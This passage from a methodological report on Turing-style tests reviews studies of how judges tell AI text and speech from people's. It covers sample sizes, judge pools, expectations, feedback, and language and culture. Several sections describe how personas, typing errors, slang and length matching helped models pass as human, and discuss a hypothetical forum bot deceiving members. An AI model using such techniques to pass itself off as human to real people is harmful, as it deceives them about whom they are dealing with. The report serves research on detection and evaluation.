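So the tester needs about 1,500 verdicts from each group, or 3,000 in total. The number falls quickly as the gap grows. Telling 60% from 70% takes about 350 verdicts per group, and telling 60% from 80% takes about 80.

Of the conversation tests above with a null result for gender, only the 2023 test was on this scale. It had 4,730 games, but the gender comparison rests on fewer independent verdicts because some judges played several games and the demographic survey was optional. The later tests were much smaller. In the first Prolific study of the three-party test, 82 women and 68 men played about 550 games as judges, which gave Jones and Bergen an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 12 points and a smaller chance of detecting anything less. In the 15-minute study, the gap would have had to be about 15 points for the same 80% chance. The three-party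 studies make a very large gender difference unlikely, but they could easily have missed a difference of five points.

Even these figures are optimistic, because several verdicts from one judge are not independent. A judge who is good at the task tends to be right repeatedly. If each judge gives m verdicts, and the correlation between two verdicts from the same judge is ρ, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many verdicts. If ρ is 0.1 and each judge gives 40 verdicts, the multiplier is 4.9, so 40 verdicts are worth about 8 independent ones, and the tester needs around 180 judges per group. Extra verdicts from each judge help less and less, and with this correlation the tester needs at least about 150 judges per group, however many verdicts each one gives.

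By this standard, Zhang and colleagues' result on gender is also fairly informative. Their caption task had 393 online judges who each saw 40 captions, which is roughly enough to detect a five-point gap if the correlation was about 0.1 and the sexes were evenly split. So it's reasonable to conclude that men and women do about equally well at the nearly impossible task of recognising machine-written captions. The 2023 test suggests the same for live conversation, but the three-party studies were too small to confirm it.

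A tester who finds no significant effect should report the estimated difference with its margin of error. If the tester writes "Women were 2 points more accurate, give or take 11" instead of "There was no effect of gender", readers can see that a gap of 10 points is still possible.

### Experience that does make a difference

Zhang and colleagues also gave their tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers better than other judges did but showed no significant difference on human answers. People who work with AI might simply suspect it everywhere, which would lead them to identify more machine answers but also mislabel more human ones. The experts don't seem to have mislabelled more human answers, so they were probably better at telling the two apart. But with so few experts, a modest drop in accuracy on human answers could have gone undetected.

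*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports a much larger effect. The researchers hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles, half written by journalists and half by a language model given the same titles. The freelancers labelled each article and explained their decision in a paragraph. Nobody told them which answers were right.

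Of the first five readers, four rarely or never used language models for writing, and they scored close to chance. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds to the fifth, who did about as well. On 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, the five frequent users together caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. The other four readers caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 3.3 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others.

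Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large, even with nine people, but its cause is less certain. The first frequent user is poor evidence that experience helps, because the researchers noticed this reader's background only after seeing the score. The four later recruits are better evidence, but they used AI for work such as editing and copywriting, so they may have been unusually careful readers before they started using ChatGPT. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test editors who avoid AI and heavy AI users who don't write for a living.

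The readers' comments suggest that the frequent users of AI had learned which words the models overuse, while the inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. The inexperienced readers also believed that people write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true.

This knowledge has limits. One frequent user caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a later OpenAI model, and none of those o1-Pro wrote when told to sound more human. Another, who hadn't used Anthropic's Claude before, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch as Claude's. A majority vote of all five users was wrong on only one of 300 articles, because their mistakes rarely coincided. But a tester who hired only one of them could have drawn the wrong conclusion about o1-Pro.

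Such experience made a large difference here, but chatbot use and knowledge of language models didn't predict judges' accuracy in Jones and Bergen's three-party tests. This is probably due in part to what the surveys asked. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day is a frequent user but has little practice in comparing its prose with a person's. The material matters too. An article of several hundred words gives a reader many chances to notice phrases that a model overuses, and a persona that writes short, misspelt messages removes most of those chances. So the results don't contradict each other, but the skill of Russell and colleagues' readers may not carry over to chat.

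Judges' confidence is a poor guide to their skill. On a scale from 1 to 5, the inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 on average, not far below the frequent users' 4.4.

| Study | Judges | Attribute | Effect on accuracy | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, two-party, 2023 | Volunteers from social media, 4,730 games | Knowledge of language models | More knowledge, higher accuracy | p = 0.012 with five attributes tested; not found again |
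| Jones and Bergen, two-party, 2024 | About 400 Prolific workers, one game each | Age | Older judges less accurate | p = 0.025 with five attributes tested; may reflect leaning |
| Jones and Bergen, three-party, 5 minutes | 126 students and 158 Prolific workers | Judge pool | Students 61% right, Prolific workers 47% | Human witnesses also differed between pools |
| Jones and Bergen, three-party, 15 minutes | 205 Prolific workers | Age, gender, education, AI experience | None found | Could easily miss a gender gap below 15 points |
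| Zhang and colleagues, single responses | 1,916 people | Gender, education | None found | Most judges close to chance |
| Zhang and colleagues, single responses | 33 AI experts and other judges | AI expertise | Better on machine answers only | Few experts |
| Rahimov and colleagues, both formats | 142 online workers in four conditions | Age, gender | None found | Gaps of 20 points or more could go unnoticed |
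| Russell and colleagues, articles | Five frequent users of AI for writing and four other readers | Use of AI for writing | 93% of AI articles caught against 57% | Nine people; writing skill may explain part of it |

### Representative, expert or target-population judges

Which judges a tester should choose depends on the claim, and there are good reasons for each of three choices.

Researchers who want to make a claim about the public usually set quotas so that their judges match the population in age, gender and education. There is little evidence that this is enough. Those attributes have had weak or inconsistent effects, while moving the same test from a campus to a recruitment site changed accuracy by 14 points, and nobody has established why. A quota sample from Prolific still consists of people who do online studies for money. Researchers would learn more by recruiting judges from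 two or three unrelated sources, and reporting each source separately, than by perfectly balancing ages within one source.

Expert judges are the better choice for finding out whether the machine can be detected at all. If they fail, ordinary judges will probably fail too, and if they succeed, the text must contain a difference that someone can use. The tester should choose experts by performance, not job title or confidence, and then measure their accuracy on new material, because luck can look like skill. If 100 people guess on 60 texts, the best of them will probably get about 40 right. Russell and colleagues' results also support using several experts and checking them again whenever a new model appears. The main drawback is that experts' scores provide almost no information about how often the machine fools anyone else.

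For a deception claim, and for most practical decisions, the best judges are members of the target population, the people who will encounter the machine. The forum's operator needs both new and long-standing members. A bank that worries about chatbots posing as relatives of its older customers needs older customers as judges, whether or not age matters in general. Such judges can be slow and expensive to recruit, and the result doesn't transfer to other groups.

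A tester who can't recruit enough of them can sometimes correct the result afterwards. Suppose 80% of the judges in a test use AI for writing and correctly identify Quill in 70% of games, while the other 20% do not use it and are right in 50%. The overall accuracy is 66%. If only 30% of the forum's members use AI for writing, the better estimate for the forum is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%. This correction works only for attributes that the tester recorded, and only if the judges in each group resemble the forum members in that group. Being able to make it is still a good reason to ask every judge about age, education and experience, even though most studies have found no effect. The question about experience should be specific, such as how often the judge edits text written by AI.

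If the budget allows, a tester can have the target population judge most of the games and then show the transcripts to a few proven experts. If the forum's members can't spot Quill but the experts can, the operator knows that Quill currently fools the members but that its messages contain clues they could learn to notice.

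## Setting what judges expect

The forum's operator can recruit the right members and still get a misleading result, because judges arrive with expectations about how many of their partners will be machines and how machines write. An organiser can influence expectations about numbers through the instructions and the format, and expectations about writing through the machine's persona and any practice the judges get. The persona has had by far the largest effect. Feedback helped judges a lot in one experiment and very little in another. Telling judges the share of machines made no detectable difference in the one experiment that tried it directly, but that was a weak test.

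### The expected share of machines

In a two-party test, a judge who reasons well combines the expected share of humans with the evidence in the conversation. In logits, the two add up:

logit(probability that the witness is human) = logit(expected share of humans) + ln(L)

The likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more probable the witness's messages would be if a person wrote them than if a machine did. Suppose two judges read the same messages equally well, and L is 2 for both. The first expects half the witnesses to be human, so she starts at 0 logits, ends at 0.69 (a 67% probability that the witness is human), and answers "human". The second expects a quarter to be human, so he starts at −1.10, ends at −0.41 (40%), and answers "machine".

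The share of witnesses a judge expects to be human matters most when the machine is hard to spot, because the evidence is then weak. In the standard model behind d′, an ideal judge with a d′ of 1.6, about as skilled as Marta or Idris, calls a machine human in 21% of games when expecting half the witnesses to be human, and in 7% when expecting a quarter. For an ideal judge with a d′ of 0.5, the same change lowers the machine's pass rate from 40% to under 1%. Real judges probably adjust much less, but even a partial adjustment could decide whether a good machine passes.

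Zhang and colleagues normally did not tell judges that half the responses in their tests came from people. In a separate version they did, and the results did not change significantly. Most judges had probably assumed something close to an even split anyway, since without the information they answered "human" on roughly 55% to 60% of the language trials. Telling some judges that 20% of the responses were human and others that 80% were would be a much stronger test of whether this information matters. Zhang and colleagues mention the possibility of telling judges different shares, but they did not try it.

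An organiser who assigns judges evenly to humans and machines need not worry much about whether to tell them so. Uneven splits are common, and leaving them unannounced is riskier. About three quarters of the judges in Jones and Bergen's 2024 test met a machine. If the judges assumed an even split, they probably answered "human" more often than they would have had they known the real share.

A three-party test avoids this problem because every judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so they all expect the same share of humans, one half. But judges still pick the witness who better fits their idea of a person, and that idea can be wrong. The format also gives judges a human for comparison, which people on a forum usually don't have. A two-party test with a known, stated share of humans may therefore be closer to the real situation when the claim is about deception on the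 forum.

### "Human or Not?" and ideas about how machines write

The largest body of evidence on what judges expect comes from the online game "Human or Not?", which the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched in April 2023. Its bots ran on models that are now old, so its pass rates are mainly of historical interest, but the players' mistakes are still instructive.

Players took turns and had 20 seconds to write each message, so a two-minute chat usually contained four or five messages from each side. They didn't have to register and could play as often as they liked. The game showed each player's tally of correct guesses, so regular players could work out when they had been wrong. It didn't show what a human partner had guessed, because the designers didn't want to reward people for imitating bots. Many players imitated bots anyway, often by starting a message with "As an AI language model".

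Each bot played a character with a name, a job and a home town. The designers gave the bots local news and weather, delayed their replies to mimic typing, and had some leave the chat if a player was offensive.

Jannai and colleagues write that players knew they would be talking to an AI at least half the time. But players were right 73% of the time with people, 60% with bots and 68% overall, which implies that bots were the partner in only about 40% of games. Players answered "human" about 60% of the time, so expecting a bot in at least half their games does not seem to have made them especially suspicious.

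Players' ideas about style had a clearer effect. In 26,000 chats that included a comment about spelling, players were right about bots only 54.7% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Jannai and colleagues suspect that these players took a spelling mistake as proof that they were talking to a person, although the designers had told many of the bots to make mistakes. Players also associated rudeness with people, and recognised bots that used vulgar language in only 52.1% of games. Judges in the Finnish test similarly took colloquial language as a sign of a person.

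Accuracy with each kind of partner also varied with what the player did:

| What the player did | Right about people | Right about bots | "Human" verdicts if half the partners were bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 73% | 60% | 57% |
| Talked about social media trends | 79.7% | 55.4% | 62% |
| Was very polite | 80.9% | 52.2% | 64% |
| Used phrases typical of AI | 80.5% | 54.6% | 63% |
| Was rude or vulgar | 76.2% | 63.6% | 56% |
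| Asked for things that AI usually refuses | 74.8% | 64.9% | 55% |

Players who talked about trends were better at recognising people and worse at recognising bots. They answered "human" more often, but were hardly better than players overall at telling people from bots. They seem to have taken almost any answer about a TikTok dance as human. Players who were rude or asked for forbidden things were better at recognising both people and bots, so those approaches may have produced useful evidence. But players chose their own approach, so these players may already have been better judges.

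In AI21 Labs' breakdown of the first two million conversations, France had the highest accuracy among the countries with the most players, at 71.3%, and India the lowest, at 63.5%. Younger players did slightly better than older ones, and women slightly better than men. These gaps are hard to interpret because overall accuracy also depends on how often each group met bots and what their human partners were like. One of the most popular messages in the game was a French question about a TikTok craze, which may have helped French players recognise each other.

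### How a persona changes the standard

In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 33% of the judges at a competition at the Royal Society in London that it was human. Critics objected that the judges forgave mistakes and gaps in knowledge that they would have held against an adult native speaker.

The likelihood ratio explains why this works. Suppose a chatbot gives a clumsy reply to 60% of questions, whoever it claims to be, while an adult native speaker does so for 5% and a 13-year-old writing in a foreign language for 40%. If the witness claims to be the adult, a clumsy reply is 12 times as probable from the machine as from a real person, and should move the judge 2.5 logits towards "machine". If the witness claims to be the 13-year-old, the reply is only 1.5 times as probable from the machine, and should move the judge just 0.4 logits.

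"Human or Not?" used the same device. One of its bots, Maria, was a production worker from Rio de Janeiro who spoke some English with many mistakes, was bad at maths and refused to answer factual questions. Each trait gave players an innocent explanation for behaviour that might otherwise have exposed her as a bot.

Goostman's 33% can't show how much of its success came from the persona. Rathi, Bergen and Jones provide better evidence in *Judging the Judges* (2025), because they gave one model, GPT-4o, several sets of instructions. Students who read the transcripts called it human 84% of the time when it was told to write informally and make spelling mistakes, 64% when it was told to be sarcastic and moody, and 30% when it was told little more than to persuade the judge it was human. The students called real people human 73% of the time. The 54-point gap between the best and worst instructions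 is far larger than any known difference between groups of judges in tests of this kind.

An informal persona can help a machine in two ways. It makes the machine's messages look more like a person's, and it changes the standard by changing which person the judge has in mind. An organiser can keep that change fair by using human witnesses who fit the same description. If Goostman's human rivals had all been Ukrainian boys writing in English, the judges' leniency would have helped them too, but it helps only the machine when the witnesses are adult native speakers.

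### Asking the questions or reading the transcript

An organiser also decides whether judges ask their own questions. In the 2024 displaced test, Rathi and colleagues found that judges who read transcripts were 16 points less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations, but the two groups came from different pools.

*Judging the Judges* drew its live judges and transcript readers from the same student population. In the live half, 111 undergraduates played 616 games, and in the other half, 50 students each read 50 of the transcripts. The live judges were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). Machines were the witness in 64% of the games, and readers were less accurate on machines. With an even mix of witnesses, the figures would have been 65.5% and 63%. Readers may still be slightly worse, but most of the 16-point gap in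 2024 probably had some other cause, such as the difference in judge pools.

Readers in the newer study also agreed with the original verdict 68% of the time, compared with 55% in 2024. People from one population may share ideas about how humans and machines write, and so draw similar conclusions from the same transcript.

Asking the questions helped surprisingly little. The live judges may not have known what to ask, or the model may have handled whatever they tried. In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, readers of collected conversations scored only 57%, but judges who questioned a person and GPT-3.5 together live were right in all ten games. The people in the collected conversations had instructions to chat as if they were texting a friend or a stranger, whereas the live judges were trying to expose the machine.

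But there were only ten games, and the format had changed too. GPT-3.5 could also give itself away by saying it was an AI program. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a Llama model without safeguards and ran 188 more trials, the judges made mistakes.

An organiser could try to avoid the expectations of human judges by using a language model as the judge, which is called an inverted test, but models have performed poorly in this role so far. In 2024, GPT-4 was right about 36% of transcripts and called real people human 35% of the time. In 2025, GPT-4o was right about 49%. It answered "human" for 81% of all transcripts and for 95% of those from the informal GPT-4o persona. It also cited perfect grammar and politeness as signs of AI much more often than human judges did.

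Newer models may judge better, but a model can also make systematic errors about style, and asking the same model for thousands of verdicts does not average them out.

### Practice with feedback

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can unlearn false ideas about AI writing. The judges were 254 Czech speakers, with an average age of 24, who read pairs of texts of about 100 words. Both texts in a pair continued the same passage, but the original author wrote one and GPT-4o wrote the other. The judges said which text was easier to read, which one a person had written and how confident they were. A random half learned the right answer after every pair, and the rest got their results only at the end.

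Over 17 pairs, judges with feedback were right 65.1% of the time and judges without it 55.4%. The odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair for the judges with feedback. At that rate, a judge who started at 55% would reach about 74% by the last pair. The judges without feedback did not improve.

Judges without feedback tended to expect AI text to be stiff and carefully prepared, like an official document. They also tended to pick the more readable text as the human one, although judges found GPT-4o's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, judges' odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when the human text seemed easier to read as when it did not. With feedback, the ratio was 3.4, so feedback weakened the false belief that human text is more readable but did not remove it.

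Judges with and without feedback were about equally confident, but those without it did worst, below chance, when they were most certain. Several of them were repeatedly wrong, probably because they kept using a backwards rule. Judges with feedback seem to have dropped such rules early.

Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They gave judges feedback during a practice phase of 16 trials for conversations and 40 for captions, then tested them without feedback. Accuracy rose slightly, but not significantly in any of the six tasks. In the eye-movement task, for example, it rose from 57.5% to 62%.

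Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. The Czech judges compared two paragraphs, and every AI paragraph came from a single model with a single set of instructions. Zhang and colleagues' judges saw one response at a time, sometimes only a word long, from several different models. A pattern that gives away one model's writing may be absent from another's. The Czech judges were also getting feedback while the researchers measured their accuracy.

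Feedback most likely teaches people the habits of a particular model, provided each text is long enough to contain them. This fits the results of one expert in Russell and colleagues' study, who caught most of GPT-4o's articles but few of o1-Pro's. Nobody has shown that the Czech judges would do better against a different model, or even against GPT-4o a month later.

Practice alone does little to improve judges. The readers in *Judging the Judges* did not improve over 50 transcripts, and *TURING*, a 2026 study of how well people identify AI texts, reports a learning effect of only 0.1 to 0.2%.

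### When judges guess the source of an answer

Expectations about AI can also affect preference tests. Organisers hide where each answer came from, but judges may guess, and the guess may affect how much they like the answer.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied this with 60 scenarios. Some were everyday choices, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were moral dilemmas, either impersonal (such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five) or personal (such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five). People and two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, answered yes or no and gave a reason. Then 230 judges, in three groups, each read about 45 answers and said whether a human or an AI had written each one, and whether they agreed with the decision and the reason.

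Judges identified the source correctly 64% of the time in the davinci-002 group and 71% in the davinci-003 group. Garcia and colleagues found that judges agreed less with answers they believed came from AI. The gap in standard deviations (Cohen's d) was 0.67 for everyday choices, 0.31 for impersonal dilemmas and 0.50 for personal ones. For personal dilemmas, judges agreed more with the answers AI had actually written than with the human ones (d = 0.49), although they tended to attribute answers they agreed with to people.

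The third group read davinci-002's answers after another model had shortened them and added typing errors. These judges identified the source less often, but they still agreed less with answers they attributed to AI. This effect was close to zero, however, for davinci-003's answers to personal dilemmas (d = 0.11).

Garcia and colleagues suggest that people favour their own group, so judges become less likely to agree with an answer once they think a machine wrote it. But the study recorded judges' beliefs about who wrote each answer rather than assigning them, so the influence could also run the other way, and a judge who dislikes an answer may conclude that only a machine could have written it. Wording could also affect both whether judges agree with an answer and whether they think AI wrote it. Judges tended to disagree with answers that talked about saving lives and counting deaths, and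 in the third group they also took such words as a sign of AI, although the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to label the same answers "human" or "AI" at random.

As a simple precaution, researchers can ask judges about quality before mentioning machines. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had a representative sample of US adults compare pairs of moral passages as if people had written all of them. The researchers then explained that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. This probably works less well now than in 2024, because more people suspect AI unprompted.

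### What to standardise, measure or leave alone

An organiser should standardise anything that could differ between judges by accident, including the instructions, the time limit, the amount of practice and a true statement of the share of witnesses that are machines. To test whether that share matters, the organiser can randomly assign judges to games with different shares, tell each group the truth and compare the groups' sensitivity and leaning. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because it changes with the mix of witnesses.

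The judges' own beliefs are worth measuring. An organiser who doesn't state the share of machines can ask judges before the first game what share they expect. The organiser can also ask whether they think machines make spelling mistakes, or whether rudeness is a sign of a person. These questions may influence their judgements, so it is safer to ask a random half of the judges before the test and the rest afterwards. The answers also record what judges expected at the time, which is useful because expectations of AI change quickly. Arena's voters, for example, became harder to please within months.

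Some expectations are part of the claim, so removing them would change what is being tested. If the forum's members believe that a typing error proves a person is writing, that belief is one reason Quill can deceive them. If they were trained out of it before the test, the result would no longer describe the members. When the claim is that a machine is humanlike, the same belief is a source of error, and judges who have practised with feedback on the machine's earlier messages provide a harder and better test.

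Suspicion is harder to handle, because members chatting normally may not be thinking about bots. Jannai and colleagues acknowledge that their game may have made players warier than they are in daily life. A test that tells judges some participants may be machines therefore probably underestimates how often Quill would go unnoticed on the forum. The operator could instead ask members to rate ordinary posts for helpfulness, include some of Quill's with an ethics board's permission, and count how many members suggest, without being asked, that a bot may be posting.

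## Matching language and culture among judges, human partners and machine

Whether a slang word or a missing comma makes a stranger seem human depends on how people write where the judge lives. A tester therefore has to choose the test's language and decide where the judges, the human witnesses and the machine's persona should come from. If these all match, the test comes closest to meeting Kabbach's condition that judges and witnesses share an idea of normal. But a test run entirely in Finnish among Finns can't show whether its result is due to the language, the judges, the human witnesses or the machine. Studies that cover several languages or countries have found clear differences in scores, including the scores of real people, but most can't identify the cause.

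### A language model passes in Finnish

Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen, who ran the Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted that judges would identify their model more often than chance, and registered this prediction before collecting any data. They expected this because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. Finns also use AI more than most Europeans, so the judges might recognise its style. The imitation games with Finnish Somalis had also suggested that majority Finns are hard to imitate.

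Participants were recruited through Tampere University's participant database in May 2026. The 66 people who signed up were 37 years old on average, and 83% used language models at least once a month. Of the 66, 36 completed a game. Each participant played two games at once, as the judge in one and the human witness in the other. In each round, the judge typed a question and saw two answers, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2. The judge then picked the human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, far longer than the 5 or 15 minutes in Jones and Bergen's tests.

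In most tests of this kind, researchers write the machine's persona, so they deserve part of the credit if it passes. Segersven and Henttonen instead described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The prompt described a Finnish student or employee aged 18 to 35 who chats casually and types quickly on a phone. This person could hesitate, forget details and dodge questions, but had to avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The researchers used the prompt in every game and added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's.

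Another team could use this procedure in a language whose slang its members don't know, but it standardises only the request, so the persona can still vary. The same request in Japanese might produce a much more formal character, and a difference between Finland and Japan could then come from the prompts. The instruction about length also helped the machine by removing a clue that judges might have used. Length was one of the features that separated GPT-5's answers from human ones in Zhao and colleagues' statistical model.

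The score of 0.03 for the final verdicts is very close to chance, although 36 verdicts leave a wide margin of error. Across all 178 rounds, judges were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times, for a score of −0.02. The researchers counted any verdict with the lowest confidence rating as undecided.

This result contradicts the prediction that the model would fail, but it doesn't show that Finnish makes no difference. The test had no English version, and Jones and Bergen's American tests used other models, personas and time limits. The same model might have done better in English.

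### Fluency or misleading cues

The two researchers sorted the 178 rounds by what the judge's verdict was based on:

| Basis of the verdict | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Selfhood, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Technical ideas about what language models can do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Situation, such as physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
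| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges did clearly worse when they relied on language than in other rounds (p < 0.001) and somewhat better when they relied on selfhood (p = 0.043). The technical approach had the highest score, but with only 24 rounds the advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.059). The categories are also rough, since the two researchers initially agreed on only 61% of rounds and settled the rest by discussion.

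Half of the judges relied on language in their first round. The most common cue was colloquial Finnish, which 16 judges cited as a sign of a person in 23 rounds. They were right in 2 of these rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In one round, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. One witness said not to worry so much about what others think. The other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first because of a missing comma and the spoken form "mee".

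A pass can mean that the machine writes like a person, that the judges use bad cues, or both. Judges who cited colloquial language were wrong in 15 of the 17 rounds they decided, which put their score far below 0. Every approach should have scored close to 0 if the machine's answers had contained no usable difference, so the answers did differ, and these judges read the difference backwards. In the 120 rounds where judges relied on something other than language, they scored about 0.13.

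The machine's fluency still mattered, because the same rule would have exposed a model that could write only formal Finnish. In earlier games with human imitators, language was consistently the most accurate cue, since outsiders got the local style wrong. The model got it right, so the rule misled the judges. A tester could estimate how much the pass depended on the rule by repeating the test with judges who know that the model writes colloquially. If they did much better than chance, the original pass would be mostly due to the outdated belief.

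The choice of human witnesses may also have contributed. The machine played someone under 36 who was used to typing on a phone, while participants were as old as 65. Nobody asked the human witnesses to write casually, and some may have written carefully because they were in a university study. The machine could have seemed more human than the people simply because its character was younger and more relaxed.

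Slang had the opposite effect in a classroom exercise in Sweden. Geoghegan (2026), in *GIFT-AI*, describes a master's course of about fifty students, about a third of them Swedish and the rest from several continents. Groups questioned a classmate and a language model in English. Students usually recognised the model quickly and found its attempts at youth slang embarrassing. But this is a teacher's observation without counts, and the models and prompts differed from the Finnish ones. At most, it suggests that slang helps a machine only when it resembles the judges' own.

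### Reading a score against people who speak the same language

Speech gives judges more evidence than text, including accent, rhythm and breathing. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech. Volunteers recorded conversations with the systems, and the researchers collected conversations between people. In an online game, 397 listeners heard dialogues of 20 to 60 seconds in their choice of Chinese or English and gave 2,968 verdicts on whether the second speaker was human.

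None of the systems passed. Listeners called them human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system and language. The systems are from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are probably out of date. The gap between languages in the results for real people is of more lasting interest. Listeners accepted real people as human 87% of the time in English but only 70% in Chinese.

This difference affects how to interpret a machine's pass rate. The table lists the pass rates of four systems and the listeners' sensitivity (d′), calculated from each system's pass rate and the human rate in the same language. A lower d′ means listeners found it harder to tell the system from a person.

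| Second speaker | "Human" verdicts, English | "Human" verdicts, Chinese | d′, English | d′, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 87% | 70% | – | – |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 31% | 11% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Doubao has the same pass rate in English and Chinese, but it is closer to the human rate in Chinese. Kimi's pass rate is nearly three times as high in English as in Chinese, yet listeners could tell it from people about equally well in both. Each pass rate is based on only about 60 verdicts on average, so it could be off by about 10 points. Even so, comparing pass rates across languages without the human rates would be misleading.

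It isn't clear why listeners judged fewer of the human speakers to be human in Chinese. Greater suspicion alone should have lowered the machines' pass rate too, but the average for the seven systems tested in both languages fell only from 19% to 17%. In logits, the pass rate fell by about 1.0 for people and 0.2 for machines. The Chinese recordings of people may have sounded less natural, since some of the human speech came from existing collections that differed between the languages. Or the listeners may have been more suspicious but the machines better at Chinese, which is plausible because five of the seven systems are Chinese.

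Accuracy was 64.2% among the listeners least familiar with AI and 78.8% among the most familiar. Gender and education made little difference, and younger listeners did better than older ones. Li and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than demographics. But only about a third of the verdicts concerned a real person, because the researchers had added dialogues made with text-to-speech software. Someone who answered "machine" every time would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the least familiar group. Familiar listeners may have been better at telling people from machines, or they may have been more suspicious. We would need separate pass rates for people and machines in each group to know which explanation is right.

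The English speakers in this study also came from different cultures. Of the 18 volunteers who could record in English, only one came from Britain and one from the United States, while six came from Indonesia. The English results are therefore weak evidence of whether a machine could pass as British or American.

### Nineteen experts in nine languages

Expert readers can often identify machine text in their own language. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 native speakers, all students or researchers in language technology, judged about 9,000 examples. In most tasks, they saw a human text and a machine text and had to pick the human one. Their average accuracy was 87.6%.

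Accuracy varied from 50% to 100%, but the kind of text seems to explain more of this variation than the language does. The Vietnamese judge was right 80% of the time with news and 51% with Wikipedia articles. Accuracy for Arabic was 93% and 100% on two sets of news and 50% on tweets. On news alone, accuracy was 80% or more in every language. A ranking of languages by average accuracy would mostly reflect which ones had Wikipedia articles or tweets in the sample.

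Many of the tasks also had only one judge, so a difference between two languages could be a difference between their judges. The Chinese results are more reliable in this respect, because all five judges who compared human and GPT-4o answers to questions from the Q&A site Zhihu were right at least 99% of the time.

Judges reported that machine texts contained fewer names, dates and places and lacked regional, cultural and religious detail. Some texts also included words from another language, such as Chinese words in a Japanese answer. Wang and colleagues asked the judges to write prompts that addressed these weaknesses. On the new texts, the same judges' average accuracy fell to 72.5%. The prompts made the writing more specific, but cultural detail remained difficult to produce. A judge who knows the local culture could therefore have an advantage over one who knows only the language.

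The Arabic tweets show how hard it is to define a native judge. They came in four dialect groups, and one person judged them all. Among Egyptian tweets, the judge labelled 52% of those by people and 47% of those by GPT-4o as human. Among Levantine tweets, the figures were 69% and 85%, so the judge labelled GPT-4o's tweets as human more often than people's. Native speakers of Arabic may know one dialect well and others mainly from television. This might explain the difference between dialects, though a single judge is not enough to confirm it. Testers should still record each judge's dialect as well as their language.

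The study also asked ten judges which texts they preferred in Chinese, Russian and Arabic. They chose the human text about half the time. They usually preferred it where they could easily spot it, but chose the machine text at least two thirds of the time where they couldn't. Wang and colleagues suspect that people are biased towards human writing once they recognise it. But the texts that were easy to identify were mostly essays and personal answers, while the hard ones were summaries and tweets, and people may write better essays and worse summaries than machines do. Russian news is a slightly better comparison because three people judged the same kind of articles. The one who identified every human text preferred the human versions, and the two who made more mistakes preferred the machine's.

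### The same task in three countries

Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, gave the same task to 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in 2022. Each participant judged either news texts, voice recordings or photographs of faces. Half of the items were real, but participants didn't know the proportion. They rated each item from −3 (definitely not human) to +3 (definitely human). The researchers excluded people who answered unusually fast or slowly, or who gave every item the same rating, which left 2,609.

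The faces were the same in all three countries, so they allow the cleanest comparison of judges:

| Country | Real faces rated human | Generated faces rated human | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 74% | 78% | 49% |
| Germany | 71% | 79% | 46% |
| China | 61% | 61% | 50% |

Accuracy was at or below chance everywhere, but Chinese participants were much less likely to rate a face as human. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden this difference. In a two-party test, the same difference in judges' tendency to answer "human" could raise or lower a machine's pass rate by about 15 points.

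Culture may not be the cause of the gap. The Chinese participants were younger and more educated, and they scored higher on a test of whether people check their first intuition. Across the whole study, people who scored higher on that test gave fewer "human" ratings. Some of the gap could also come from people who chose the midpoint, "unsure", which doesn't count as "human" in these figures. Trust in other people is a less likely explanation, because more trusting participants gave more "human" ratings and average trust was highest in China.

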